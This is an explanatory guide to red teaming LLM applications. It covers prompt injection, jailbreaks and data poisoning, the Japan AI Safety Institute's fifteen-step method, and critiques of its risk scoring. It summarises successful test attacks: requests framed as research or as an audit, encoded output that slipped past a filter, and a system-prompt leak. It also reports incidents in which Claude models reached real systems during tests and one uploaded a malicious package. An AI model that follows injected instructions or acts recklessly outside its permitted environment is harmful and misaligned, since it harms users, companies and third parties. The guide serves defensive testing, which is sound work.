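# Red-teaming guidance for AI developers on prompt injection and data poisoning

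## What red teaming an AI system means

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or tools attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses and fix them. Armies and computer-security teams practised it long before AI developers did. In AI, the target is usually an application built around a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text and runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Public bodies, standards groups and companies have published red-teaming guidance for developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is among the most detailed and takes a developer through an exercise in fifteen steps.

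The two attacks that matter most here are prompt injection and data poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text a model reads so that the model follows them instead of the developer's. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour. Testers can try prompt injection by sending inputs to a finished system. This mostly fails for data poisoning, because the attacker did the damage during training and it may show only on an input that nobody thinks to try.

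### Origins

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a Prussian tabletop war game from 1812 in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to play the attacker against classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps this older sense in its online glossary, which defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what damage a successful attack would do and which defences work.

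Meanwhile, academic researchers were attacking machine learning itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, dates the first work on evasion (altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it) to 1988. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks. Researchers also poisoned a generator of computer worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

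Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, first looked for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Language models changed what most people meant by red teaming. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew of the term, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and in October 2023 a US executive order called for guidelines on the practice.

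### How the definitions differ

The Japan AI Safety Institute defines red teaming as a way of evaluating whether an organisation's countermeasures and "response structure" work, based on how attackers attack AI systems. The purpose is to find vulnerabilities and harden the system against them. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Vassilev and colleagues give a longer version, which adds that the testing often uses adversarial methods and includes undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse among the flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the executive order had used similar words and gave harmful or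 discriminatory outputs as examples of flaws.

The Japanese definition requires an attacker, while NIST's treats one as usual but not essential. Microsoft's red team, for example, has posed as a distressed user to see whether a chatbot's replies might do harm. That scenario has no attacker, so it fits NIST's wording easily and the Japanese wording badly, although the Japan AI Safety Institute also tells testers to consider users who come across harmful information by accident. The Japanese definition also covers the people who must react when an attack gets through, whereas NIST's short entry mentions only flaws in the AI system.

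Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator, defines red teaming much more narrowly, as entering a series of prompts into a model to see whether it generates harmful content. Red teaming of this kind would find poisoned training data only by luck. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to this narrowing because a focus on prompts leaves out model theft, data poisoning and every AI system that does not take natural-language input.

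Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly still, as an exercise in critical thinking. They say it should start before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through seven stages until the system is retired. This definition covers a good deal of ordinary project review, but one of the seven stages is data gathering, when a developer has the best chance of catching poisoned data.

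Practitioners have not settled on a definition of red teaming either. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' models described it as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk-management expert described it as checking in advance that a model will not output harmful content. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming in April 2025, and its scope lists definitions first.

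### Red teaming and its neighbours

A company might, for example, give its staff a chatbot that uses internal documents to answer questions about leave, expenses or a customer contract. The chatbot can also open a support ticket or send an email for an employee. The company rents the underlying model from a supplier through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

The company might have looked at benchmark scores when choosing a supplier. A benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts and scores the answers automatically, which makes models easy to compare. Ofcom describes one from the industry group ML Commons with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. None of those prompts is about this company's salary folder, so a red team would write one and base its next attempt on the reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure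 harms that are already defined, while a red team can find new ones, which may later be used in a benchmark.

Penetration testing is closer to AI red teaming. In NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under specific constraints try to circumvent a system's security features. At the company, they would probe the login page, the servers and the permissions on the document store. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, treats a red team exercise as an extension of this work that also tests the organisation's ability to defend itself and includes attacks on staff by email, telephone or conversation. AI red teams do some of the same things. One Microsoft operation found a flaw that did not involve the model: a video-processing AI application relied on an outdated media library, through which a crafted video file could reach internal resources. AI red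 teaming adds attacks that consist of ordinary sentences and exploit how a model responds to them.

NIST defines an *audit* as an independent review of records and activities to judge whether controls are adequate and whether the organisation complied with its policies. Unlike a red team, an auditor does not attack the system. For the chatbot, an auditor would ask who may edit the document store, and for evidence that somebody fixed the faults the last red team reported.

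Jailbreaking is one technique used in red teaming. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A red team will probably try several, but it can also succeed without any. For example, if a salary spreadsheet was accidentally included in a chatbot's document store, an employee could learn what a colleague earns simply by asking. The Japan AI Safety Institute works through a similar scenario, in which an attacker posing as a member of the organisation obtains another member's confidential details from an internal database.

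### The parts of the chatbot, and who can reach them

An input filter first checks the employee's question, called the user prompt, for forbidden terms or known attacks. The application then searches the document store for relevant passages and adds them to the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It puts the system prompt before this text. The system prompt contains the developers' standing instructions, such as to answer from the documents and never disclose pay, and the employee does not see it. The model receives all of this as text and writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, sometimes over several steps. A system that works this way is called an agent. An output filter checks the final reply before the employee sees it.

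The supplier trained the model on text gathered largely from the internet. The company then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on its own past help-desk answers.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers of such systems by four capabilities. An attacker with query access can send the model input. One with resource control can change material that the model will read at run time. One with training data control can insert or alter training examples, and one with model control can change the model's internal parameters. These capabilities apply to the chatbot as follows.

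| Part | How an attacker reaches it | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | By logging in, as an employee or with a stolen account | Query access |
| System prompt | By typing input that overrides it or makes the model reveal it | Query access |
| Retrieved documents | By editing a page in the store, or getting a file or web page into it | Resource control |
| Filters | By wording or encoding text so that it passes | Query access or resource control |
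| Tools | By getting the model to call them, or through a flaw in the tool's own code | Query access or resource control |
| Fine-tuning data | By altering the help-desk records, or through the chat window if the company trains on chat logs | Training data control |
| Supplier's training data | By publishing or altering pages that the supplier collects | Training data control |
| Model | By tampering with it at the supplier, or through an open fine-tuning service | Model control |

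A red team with a login and permission to plant a test document can work on the first five rows, but not the last three. In its worked example, the Japan AI Safety Institute excludes training and fine-tuning data from the exercise because they may not be available for a commercial model. It makes one exception, for systems that keep fine-tuning themselves on data from daily use. For these, it says testers should plan attacks on the route by which that data arrives.

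Planting a false document in the store changes what the chatbot reads but not the model itself, though it can look like data poisoning and people sometimes call it that. Deleting the document stops the chatbot from reading it, whereas the effect of tampered training data persists in the model after the data are deleted.

### What the testers know

Black-box testers start with no knowledge of the system's internals. White-box testers know its design and internals, and grey-box testers know some of them. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do lets testers see how a system fares in the worst case. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires only "sufficient" knowledge for white-box tests and, for planning, treats grey-box tests as a special case of them.

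Testers who use a model through an API can only send text and get text back. They cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or use them to compute how a small change in the input would change the output. The supplier may also keep its safeguards secret, provide few logs and cap the number of queries. The institute concludes that black-box testing is basically the only option for a commercial model.

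That applies to the model alone. The company wrote the chatbot's system prompt and application code, so its testers can read both. They can run a white-box test of the application around a black-box model, and the institute recommends setting the level separately for each component. The level also depends on which attacker the team wants to imitate. An outsider starts with very little information, while a disgruntled developer may know how the filters work because they wrote them.

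Testers who cannot see inside the model probably lose less than one would expect when they test for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, and sometimes better. Attackers can also compute an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some of these attacks work there too. The loss is serious for poisoning, because testers who cannot see the training data cannot search it for tampered examples.

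### Why language models are awkward to test

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. When it fails to, the result may be SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many security problems in LLM applications to a similar flaw, since instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In the chatbot, the system prompt, the employee's question and the retrieved passages all arrive as text, so the model may follow a sentence in an expenses policy that reads like an order. Developers can train a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think such measures only reduce the risk. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.

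The range of possible inputs is a second difficulty. A tester can work through the odd values for a date field, but a chatbot accepts anything a person can write, in many languages and encodings, and increasingly images as well. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused illegal requests when they typed them but often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, some long enough prompt will produce it. No team can try every input, so the Japan AI Safety Institute tells testers to concentrate on the risks that matter in the system's field and to ask specialists in that field what those are.

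Chance also affects the results, because an LLM may answer the same question differently on two occasions. One failed attack therefore proves little. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each independent try has about a 60 percent chance of failing fifty times in a row. Testers need to decide beforehand what counts as success and how often to repeat each attempt, and to log the conditions of every run. Even then, the institute warns, the failure of all a red team's attacks does not show that a real attacker would fail.

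### Two borderline cases

Suppose the company buys a scanner that sends a thousand stored attack prompts to the chatbot every night and counts the refusals. This is red teaming by NIST's wording, since it is structured and looks for flaws, but by Ofcom's account it looks more like a benchmark, because the prompts are the same for every target. Computer security practitioners made this distinction some time ago. The NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* requires penetration testing to go "beyond automated vulnerability scanning".

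Red teaming can be automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes automated red teaming as typically using three models: one attacks, one is the target and one judges the result. The attacking model can revise its prompts based on that judgement, with no person involved. The scanner's stored list cannot adapt in this way, and it contains only known attacks, which the supplier of a current commercial model has often dealt with. A scanner that only types into the chat window also cannot plant a document in the store. The nightly scan is still worth having, particularly for catching old faults that return after an update, but it is better to treat it as one of a red team's tools than as a substitute for the team.

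Public contests are harder to classify. At DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in an event that the White House co-hosted. The tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET judged this kind of prompt hacking closer to stress testing than to red teaming as security professionals understand it. But *Reality Check* (2025) points out that members of the public can find failures that experts would not anticipate, for instance across languages and cultures.

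Prizes draw contestants to wherever the points are, so the easiest faults may attract hundreds of entries while others get none. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) identifies the main aim of AI red teaming as a view of everything that could go wrong with a system, and such uneven coverage works against that. Organisers can partly correct for it by awarding points for new kinds of failure. A contest counts as red teaming, as a black-box test of whatever the contestants could reach, if the developers receive the successful attacks and repair what they can, but it is only a competition if the results go no further than a leaderboard. In either case, contestants who can only type prompts cannot inspect the training data, so thousands of them could use a poisoned model without discovering the problem unless somebody happened to type the words that trigger it.

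## How a structured exercise runs, from risk scenario to retest

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides a red-teaming exercise into three processes: planning, attack, and reporting and repair. It published the first version of its guide in September 2024 and then tried the method on a chatbot that answers questions using a company's documents. Version 1.10 followed in March 2025, with sample reports in Japanese and an annex that explains each step. The institute's website still listed that version as the latest in August 2026, though it expects to revise the guide further.

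The table below lists the fifteen steps and what each produces. The manager is responsible for developing and providing the system, and the planner designs and carries out the attacks.

| Process | Step | Who leads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1. Decide to launch | Manager or security department, with executives' approval | A proposal with purpose, structure, schedule and cost |
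| Planning | 2. Find resources | Manager | Budget, staff, tools and any contract with outside testers |
| Planning | 3. Plan | Red team | A plan that fixes scope, type of test and dates |
| Planning | 4. Prepare the environment | Red team and manager | Accounts, access rights, logs and notices to people affected |
| Planning | 5. Confirm escalation | Red team and manager | Stop criteria and a list of whom to call |
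| Attack | 6. Develop risk scenarios | Planner, with everyone else | A ranked list of what could go wrong |
| Attack | 7. Develop attack scenarios | Planner | Plans for making it go wrong |
| Attack | 8. Attack | Planner | Written procedures and their results |
| Attack | 9. Keep records | Red team | Logs and screenshots |
| Attack | 10. Close down | Planner | Deleted test accounts and restored defences |
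| Repair | 11. Analyse | Planner | Confirmed preconditions and likely damage |
| Repair | 12. Report results | Planner | A factual report, which the manager reviews |
| Repair | 13. Write the final report | Manager | An assessment of business impact and possible fixes |
| Repair | 14. Plan improvements | Manager, with executives' approval | A plan with priorities |
| Repair | 15. Follow up | Manager | Progress reports and, if necessary, a retest |

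Developers go through the full sequence before they first release a system. Later, they can pick the steps they need to test one component or one new threat. The order is flexible, and the institute expects teams to go back and forth within step 6 as brainstorming turns up new ideas.

A full exercise takes considerable work. The sample final report, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), which has the same Japanese title as the guide, has a schedule that runs over four months and lists seventeen staff, eight of them on the red team. The institute lets organisations fit the team to their size, so a small developer can presumably combine several roles, as long as the planner and the manager are different people.

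### Who takes part, and why the planner is independent

Planners with the right skills may be hard to find. The institute asks that they know about attack methods, real incidents and defences, and have practical skill in carrying out attacks. They may also need help from conventional security testers. A company without a qualified planner can hire one from outside. Because outside testers may see confidential material, the institute advises a contract that covers secrecy and security measures, forbids subcontracting and allows audits. It also suggests a clause on liability for any damage the exercise causes.

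Data scientists and domain experts help the planner work out what could go wrong. In a hospital, these experts might be doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. For the company chatbot in the previous section, someone from the personnel department could say which pay details are confidential and whom a leak would hurt.

The manager supplies the system diagrams and the test environment, tracks how the exercise affects the release date, and fixes the problems found. Executives approve the exercise at the start and the improvement plan at the end. Staff from risk management, information security and IT help judge the consequences of an attack. If the system passes information to other systems, someone who knows those connections should also join.

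The institute requires the planner to be independent of the manager but does not explain why. The likely reason is a conflict of interest, since every serious finding means more work for the manager's team and may delay the release. People who built a system also tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

This independence has limits. In the institute's process, the manager secures the budget, hires any outside planner, checks the planner's report for factual errors and then writes the final report that executives may read. A manager who wanted an easy result could narrow the scope beforehand or play down the findings afterwards, without interfering in the tests. The institute wants executives to oversee the exercise, which helps, but they may see only the manager's version of the findings. Sending them the planner's report as well would take almost no extra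 work.

### Where to test, and when to stop

In step 3, the red team decides whether to attack the live system, a staging copy (a replica for testing under similar conditions) or the development environment. Testing the live system shows how it behaves in real use, but the extra load may slow it down for ordinary users. If the system keeps learning from conversations, the testers' hostile inputs may also change its later behavior, so the institute tells teams to discuss beforehand to what extent they can restore it. A staging copy avoids most of these problems, but the results may differ from those on the live system. For example, the company's staging chatbot might search a small set of sample documents and never find the misplaced salary spreadsheet.

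The team also decides how far to take an attack. It can point out that an attack looks possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it through. If the testers want to know whether a chatbot can wipe a server, they can probably stop once they have shown that the model writes the command and that the application would run it, so no data is lost. Because other customers share commercial services, the institute rules out flooding such a service with queries, or sending even one query that would use up its resources.

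In step 4 the team obtains accounts, keys and logs, and tells the people whose systems the attacks might affect. Because attacks can set off many intrusion-detection alerts, the institute allows the team to ask for some monitoring to be switched off or for alerts to be ignored. But it also instructs the team to report whether the system's operators noticed a successful attack, and operators whose alerts are off will probably notice very little. A team could avoid this problem by suppressing alerts during bulk testing, then leaving them on for a few complete attacks that the staff watching the alerts aren't told about.

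Suppressed alerts could also hide a real attack during the exercise. The institute warns teams to prepare for one, because staff might mistake it for part of the test and respond late or wrongly.

In step 5, the red team and the manager plan for accidents by agreeing on how much damage the exercise might do, when to stop it and how to repair what it breaks. If the organisation already has a procedure for security incidents, they follow it. They also agree on whom to tell immediately about an urgent vulnerability, since the report may be weeks away. The institute gives no examples of when to stop, but testers of the company chatbot could stop if a test email leaves the company, a real employee's pay appears on the screen or ordinary users start to wait noticeably longer for answers.

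Stop criteria are of little use if testers are wrong about what the test environment can reach. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

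The attackers in those tests were AI models, and the institute also suggests AI agents as a tool for red teams. However, its preparations in step 4 do not include checking that the test environment is cut off from outside networks. A simple check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the exercise starts. The network itself also has to block outside connections, because telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not stop its traffic.

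### From system diagram to attack scenario

A risk scenario describes what could go wrong, where in the system, and what harm it would cause. An attack scenario is a plan for making that happen, including the environment, the access point and the techniques. The institute has the planner start from the risk so that the team spends its time on harms that would matter to the organisation.

The planner starts with a diagram of the system and traces how information flows into the model and out to other components. Knowing each component's maker, version and permissions helps, because a plug-in with more permissions than it needs can turn a small fault into a large one. The planner then marks the information that needs protection, such as personal data or the company's know-how. The team also decides how much each of seven concerns matters for this system: harmful output, misinformation, fairness,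 high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. For example, a system that handles no personal data does not need strong privacy protection.

Next, the planner looks at how the system uses the model, which the institute breaks down into three usage patterns.

The first pattern concerns how the model's output is used. A bad summary may mislead the people who read it, but a bad output can do damage directly if the system turns it into a database query or an operating-system command. The company chatbot falls between these cases because it can open tickets and send email.

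The second concerns what the model reads. A model with no access to databases or the internet gives an attacker few ways into the system's resources. Somebody could have put malicious material in an internal database, and an outsider can plant it on a web page. The chatbot reads a document store that many employees can edit.

The third concerns how the model was trained, and therefore who could have tampered with the training data. For the company chatbot, the planner should ask in particular who could have altered the help-desk answers used for fine-tuning.

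For each risk scenario, the planner then asks whether the attack can reach the model, whether the model will comply, and whether the harmful output can leave the system. The institute gives one example for each usage pattern.

| Usage pattern and risk | Does the attack get in? | Does the model comply? | Does the harm get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: the system runs commands that the model writes | Can a malicious prompt get past the input checks? | Does the model write a command that the developers did not expect? | Does the system run the command, and what does it damage? |
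| Reading: the system searches an internal database | Does the database hold more confidential details about staff than it needs? | Does the model disclose them to somebody posing as a member of staff? | Do the details get past the output checks? |
| Training: end users see the model's answers | Do the training data contain biased material? | Does the model give an unfair answer instead of refusing? | Does the unfair answer reach users? |

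For the commands in the first row, the planner explains to the others that a malicious prompt might make the model write any command. Data scientists and security staff assess whether this is feasible and conclude that such a command could easily destroy or shut down the whole system. The manager, the domain experts and the risk department then consider the possible business effects of a shutdown, such as lost sales, a damaged reputation, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. The planner writes attack scenarios only after these steps.

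Asking the questions separately shows which defence stopped an attack. If a harmful request gets in and the model complies, but the output filter catches the answer, the system is relying on that filter alone. A tester who sees only the blocked reply might conclude that the system is safe, even though an attacker could still try to disguise the output to get past the filter.

In the training row, testers of a rented model usually have to start with the second question because they cannot see the data they need to answer the first.

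The team rarely has time for every attack scenario, so it ranks them, drops any that would raise ethical, legal or social problems, and runs as many of the rest as the budget allows. The institute asks that the report include high-risk scenarios even if the team decided not to run them, so that readers do not assume the system passed tests that were never run.

### Seven scenarios for a document chatbot

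The annex applies this method to a chatbot that uses RAG to answer employees' questions from an internal knowledge base. According to the institute's sample report, the employees use it for security work, which affects what counts as harmful. The chatbot should explain how a hacking technique works, since employees may need to know, but it should not produce pornography or information about weapons of mass destruction. The team set a high level for control of harmful output, misinformation and security, a medium level for privacy and robustness, and a low level for fairness and unintended use.

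It then gave each risk scenario two scores from 1 to 3. Feasibility is 3 if an attacker needs only common tools and no special knowledge, 2 if the attack takes basic technical knowledge and some adaptation, and 1 if it takes advanced expertise or special privileges. Impact is 3 for a complete shutdown or a direct leak of confidential information, 2 for a partial leak or the temporary loss of a function, and 1 for minor faults. The institute adds the two:

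risk = feasibility + impact

A total of 5 or 6 is high, and the organisation needs to act in the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is medium, and the organisation can act now or when it next replaces the system. A total of 2 is low and requires no action in the current system. The team's ratings were as follows.

| Risk scenario | Feasibility | Impact | Sum | Team's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
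| R-1: malicious prompts get round the system's rules | High | High | 6 | High |
| R-2: somebody contaminates the knowledge base | Medium | High | 5 | High |
| R-3: an attacker overloads the system | Medium to high | High | 5 to 6 | High |
| R-4: malicious input produces harmful answers | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium to high |
| R-5: the chatbot shows users documents they have no right to see | Low | High | 4 | Medium to low |
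| R-6: an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake | High | High | 6 | High |
| R-7: garbled or unexpected input makes the output unstable | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium |

The team rated contamination of the knowledge base, for example, as a high risk, with a score of 5 from adding feasibility and impact. The planner identified the knowledge base as a weak point and false documents as the method. The technical experts rated feasibility as medium (2) because the attack requires some expertise, access to the process for updating documents, and poor checks on what goes in. They rated impact as high (3) because false documents would undermine the reliability of the whole system, perhaps for a long time. The team's list of possible attackers included an ordinary employee with the right to register documents and a manager who abuses the power to approve them. The likely victims included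 new recruits who rely on the chatbot and executives who make decisions for the whole company.

Scenario R-5 is the only one the team did not test. The team first rated its feasibility as medium to high, then lowered it to low because the environment did not manage access rights. Presumably they reasoned that an attacker cannot exploit mismatched permissions where none exist. But a chatbot that does not manage access rights shows every document to every user, which is the harm the scenario describes. The sum was still 4, a medium risk, and the worksheet's rule is to test everything rated medium or above. The team wrote down "medium to low" instead and dropped the scenario.

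### What adding the scores hides

The scores are ordinal, so they rank the levels but do not measure the distance between them. An impact of 3 is worse than an impact of 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Adding the scores assumes that every step on a scale is equal and that a step in feasibility matters as much as a step in impact.

This makes very different risks look alike. A total of 4 can mean a disaster that only an expert could cause, a moderate problem that takes moderate skill, or a nuisance that anybody could cause. To put invented figures on this, suppose that low, medium and high impact mean losses of $10,000, $100,000 and $10 million, and that low, medium and high feasibility mean chances of 1, 10 and 50 percent. The expected losses are then:

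- high impact, low feasibility: $10 million × 0.01 = $100,000
- medium impact, medium feasibility: $100,000 × 0.10 = $10,000
- low impact, high feasibility: $10,000 × 0.50 = $5,000

All three score 4, although the first is twenty times as costly as the last.

The ranking can also change with the numbers chosen for each level. On the institute's scale, an easy attack with medium impact scores 5 and a difficult one with high impact scores 4, so the team would deal with the easy attack first. If the team scored impact as 1, 2 and 5 instead, which keeps the levels in the same order, the easy attack would still score 5, but the difficult one would score 6 and come first.

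The definitions also leave room for argument. To contaminate the knowledge base, an attacker needs permission to update it. The team rated this as medium feasibility, but the criteria for low feasibility include special privileges. A feasibility score of 1 instead of 2 would bring the total to 4, and the company could wait until it next replaced the system. But an employee who already has permission may find the attack very easy. The score therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker that the total doesn't show.

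The institute presents the calculation only as an example and lets organisations use their own. A rough scale helps because few companies have the data to estimate real probabilities, and because it gets people from several departments to discuss the same risk. But it would be safer to record both scores and the assumed attacker next to the total, and to review every high-impact scenario separately.

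### What the sample exercise found

In the institute's sample final report, the testers first ran about 10,000 stored inputs against the model alone to prepare for attacking the whole system. They had also turned each of the seven risk scenarios into three attack scenarios, one for each of the three questions, and written 70 procedures from the resulting 21. After dropping R-5, they ran 61 of these procedures, plus 12 more that they changed and 27 that they made up along the way, for a total of 100.

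Seven of these succeeded or may have succeeded. Four were procedures that the testers had prepared, one was a modified version and two were new. None of the prepared procedures succeeded for R-1, which shared the highest score, but a new one got the model to ignore its instructions. A team that had only worked through its list would have missed three of the seven. The rate of seven out of a hundred is harder to interpret, because the testers chose the procedures themselves and did not always check that an attack had worked.

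The report groups the seven into three vulnerabilities.

The chatbot was vulnerable to prompt injection. One procedure overrode the format that the system prompt required. Another presented a harmful request as research and built up to it in stages. A third presented the request as an official audit and asked for the answer in encoded form, which got past the output filter.

The chatbot also disclosed confidential documents. Testers found them by asking for documents with confidentiality labels, or for ones whose security settings differed from the rest. In a third procedure, they asked for a summary of one document, then for related documents, and finally for their level of confidentiality.

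The last vulnerability was a possible leak of the system prompt. The testers used an instruction in Japanese to obtain what looked like part of the prompt.

The testers made the exercise easier by assuming that somebody had already uploaded a confidential document by mistake and that an attacker had already planted a contaminated one. This is a reasonable way to test what a chatbot does with such documents, but it cannot show how easily they would get into a real knowledge base, which was the main uncertainty in the feasibility score for R-2.

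The exercise also reveals little about the harm that contamination would do. Only one of the seven procedures for R-2 succeeded, and it exposed the presence of confidential documents. In none of the seven, as the report describes them, does the chatbot repeat a planted falsehood. The report says the testers did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true, so they could have missed the main effect of a contaminated document, a false answer that looks like any other.

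After the tests, the report scored the vulnerabilities on the same scale. It gave three of the four prompt injection risks high impact and low feasibility, for a total of 4. The fourth had medium impact and low feasibility, which should total 3, although the report prints 4. The confidential documents scored 2 + 2 = 4, and the leaked system prompt 1 + 1 = 2. The report concludes that the company does not need to take urgent measures because there was no high-risk vulnerability.

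Before the tests, malicious prompts and mistaken uploads each scored 6. Surprisingly, the related vulnerabilities each scored 4 after testers had made a malicious prompt work and accessed confidential documents. Scores for a scenario and for a specific vulnerability need not match, and the report gives some reasons for less concern. Only employees use the chatbot, they review its answers before any customer sees them, and no other system acts on its output. These conditions limit the harm from an offensive answer or a malicious command. They do not explain why prompt injection was rated less feasible than before, or why the leak of a confidential document was rated as only medium impact when the scale gives direct leaks a 3. In the institute's process the manager writes this report, and here the manager's scores determine whether anything is urgent.

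### From report to repair

The rest of the work depends on good records. The institute advises testers to keep everything an automated tool logs. For manual attacks, it suggests using a proxy, a program between the tester and the system that captures every input. Testers should also take a screenshot when an attack succeeds. After the attacks, they tell everyone concerned, close the temporary accounts and restore any defences they had relaxed. The institute's list for this step does not mention planted documents, but a team that has put a false expenses policy in the store also has to remove it, because leaving it there would contaminate the knowledge base.

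The planner's factual report gives the dates, the preconditions, the route of each attack and the full list of scenarios. For each successful attack, it also gives the actual input and response, the reason for counting it as a success and the possible consequences for the system. The manager and others check the report for errors. The manager's final report then covers the consequences for the business and possible repairs. Both reports need careful protection because an attacker could use a list of attacks that work.

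The team reports an urgent vulnerability at once, without waiting for any of this. For the others, the institute recommends emergency measures, then provisional ones, and finally a fundamental fix. If the chatbot discloses salaries, the company can delete the spreadsheet the same day and exclude the personnel folder from searches within the week. Limiting search results to files each employee is allowed to see may have to wait for the next release. The institute also recommends measures to detect and respond to attacks as well as prevent them, and changes to how people work. In this case, a second person could approve each upload.

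The sample report's repairs are mostly technical. To resist prompt injection, it proposes separating the system prompt more clearly from what the user types and filtering out text that might override it. To protect confidential documents, it proposes scanning each uploaded file for confidentiality labels, including text in scanned images, and controlling access according to each document's sensitivity. It also suggests detecting and blocking requests to reveal the system prompt. The form's space for changes in procedure is empty for two of the three vulnerabilities. The upload scan would miss an unlabelled salary spreadsheet, so the access controls are probably the more important repair.

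The institute does not expect any filter to stop every attack, so it recommends several layers of defence and continual adjustment.

### Retesting, and when to start again

Step 15 is to check that the repairs worked. The institute lets the manager do this by checking settings, reviewing documents or, if necessary, running the attacks again. Checking settings can confirm that a filter is on, but testers have to run an attack to find out whether the filter stops it. They can use the records from the first exercise to repeat the same attack several times under the same conditions. They should then vary the wording, because a filter that blocks the exact sentence in the report may let through a paraphrase.

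It is unclear who should carry out the retest. The institute dissolves the red team before step 15, once executives have approved the improvement plan. The sample report assigns the follow-up, including any further red teaming, to the project team that owns the system. Unless that team calls the planner back, the people who made the repairs will also judge them, which the independence rule was meant to prevent. A company could avoid this by including the retest in the planner's original contract.

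The institute does not regard one exercise as enough. It recommends further ones at intervals, and also when:

- the developers change the system prompt;
- they add or alter a security measure;
- they train the model further;
- the system learns from its users' conversations;
- the world, or the data that the system receives, has drifted away from what the developers expected;
- somebody discovers a new kind of attack.

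Some of these changes are easy to overlook. Editing a system prompt takes a minute and may not feel like a new release, but it changes the instructions an attacker is trying to override. If a company rents its model, the supplier may update it, so the company needs to find out when that happens.

New connections to other systems can matter even more. In its sample report, the institute rates malicious commands as a small risk because no other system runs the chatbot's output, but it warns that this could change as the company adds functions. If the company later connected the chatbot to a tool that runs scripts, the encoded output that got past the filter could do damage, even with the model, prompt and filter unchanged.

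## How developers test for prompt injection

In the sample exercise, the tester who got an encoded answer past the output filter used direct prompt injection, typing the request into the chat window. Someone without a login could have tried indirect prompt injection, using a document the chatbot reads to influence it. The two attacks need different tests.

### Whose instructions, and who suffers

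NIST (Vassilev et al., 2025) classifies an attack as direct when the attacker is the system's main user. In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides higher-ranking instructions, such as the system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the system will read. A jailbreak instead targets the model's trained refusals.

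Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complains that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whose instructions the attack overrides and who is harmed if it works.

| Attack | Whose instructions it overrides | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The application developer's | The company running the application, or people whose data it holds |
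| Indirect prompt injection | The user's, and often the application developer's | Often the user |
| Jailbreak | The model developer's, which the model learned as refusals | Other people, if the output helps somebody to hurt them |

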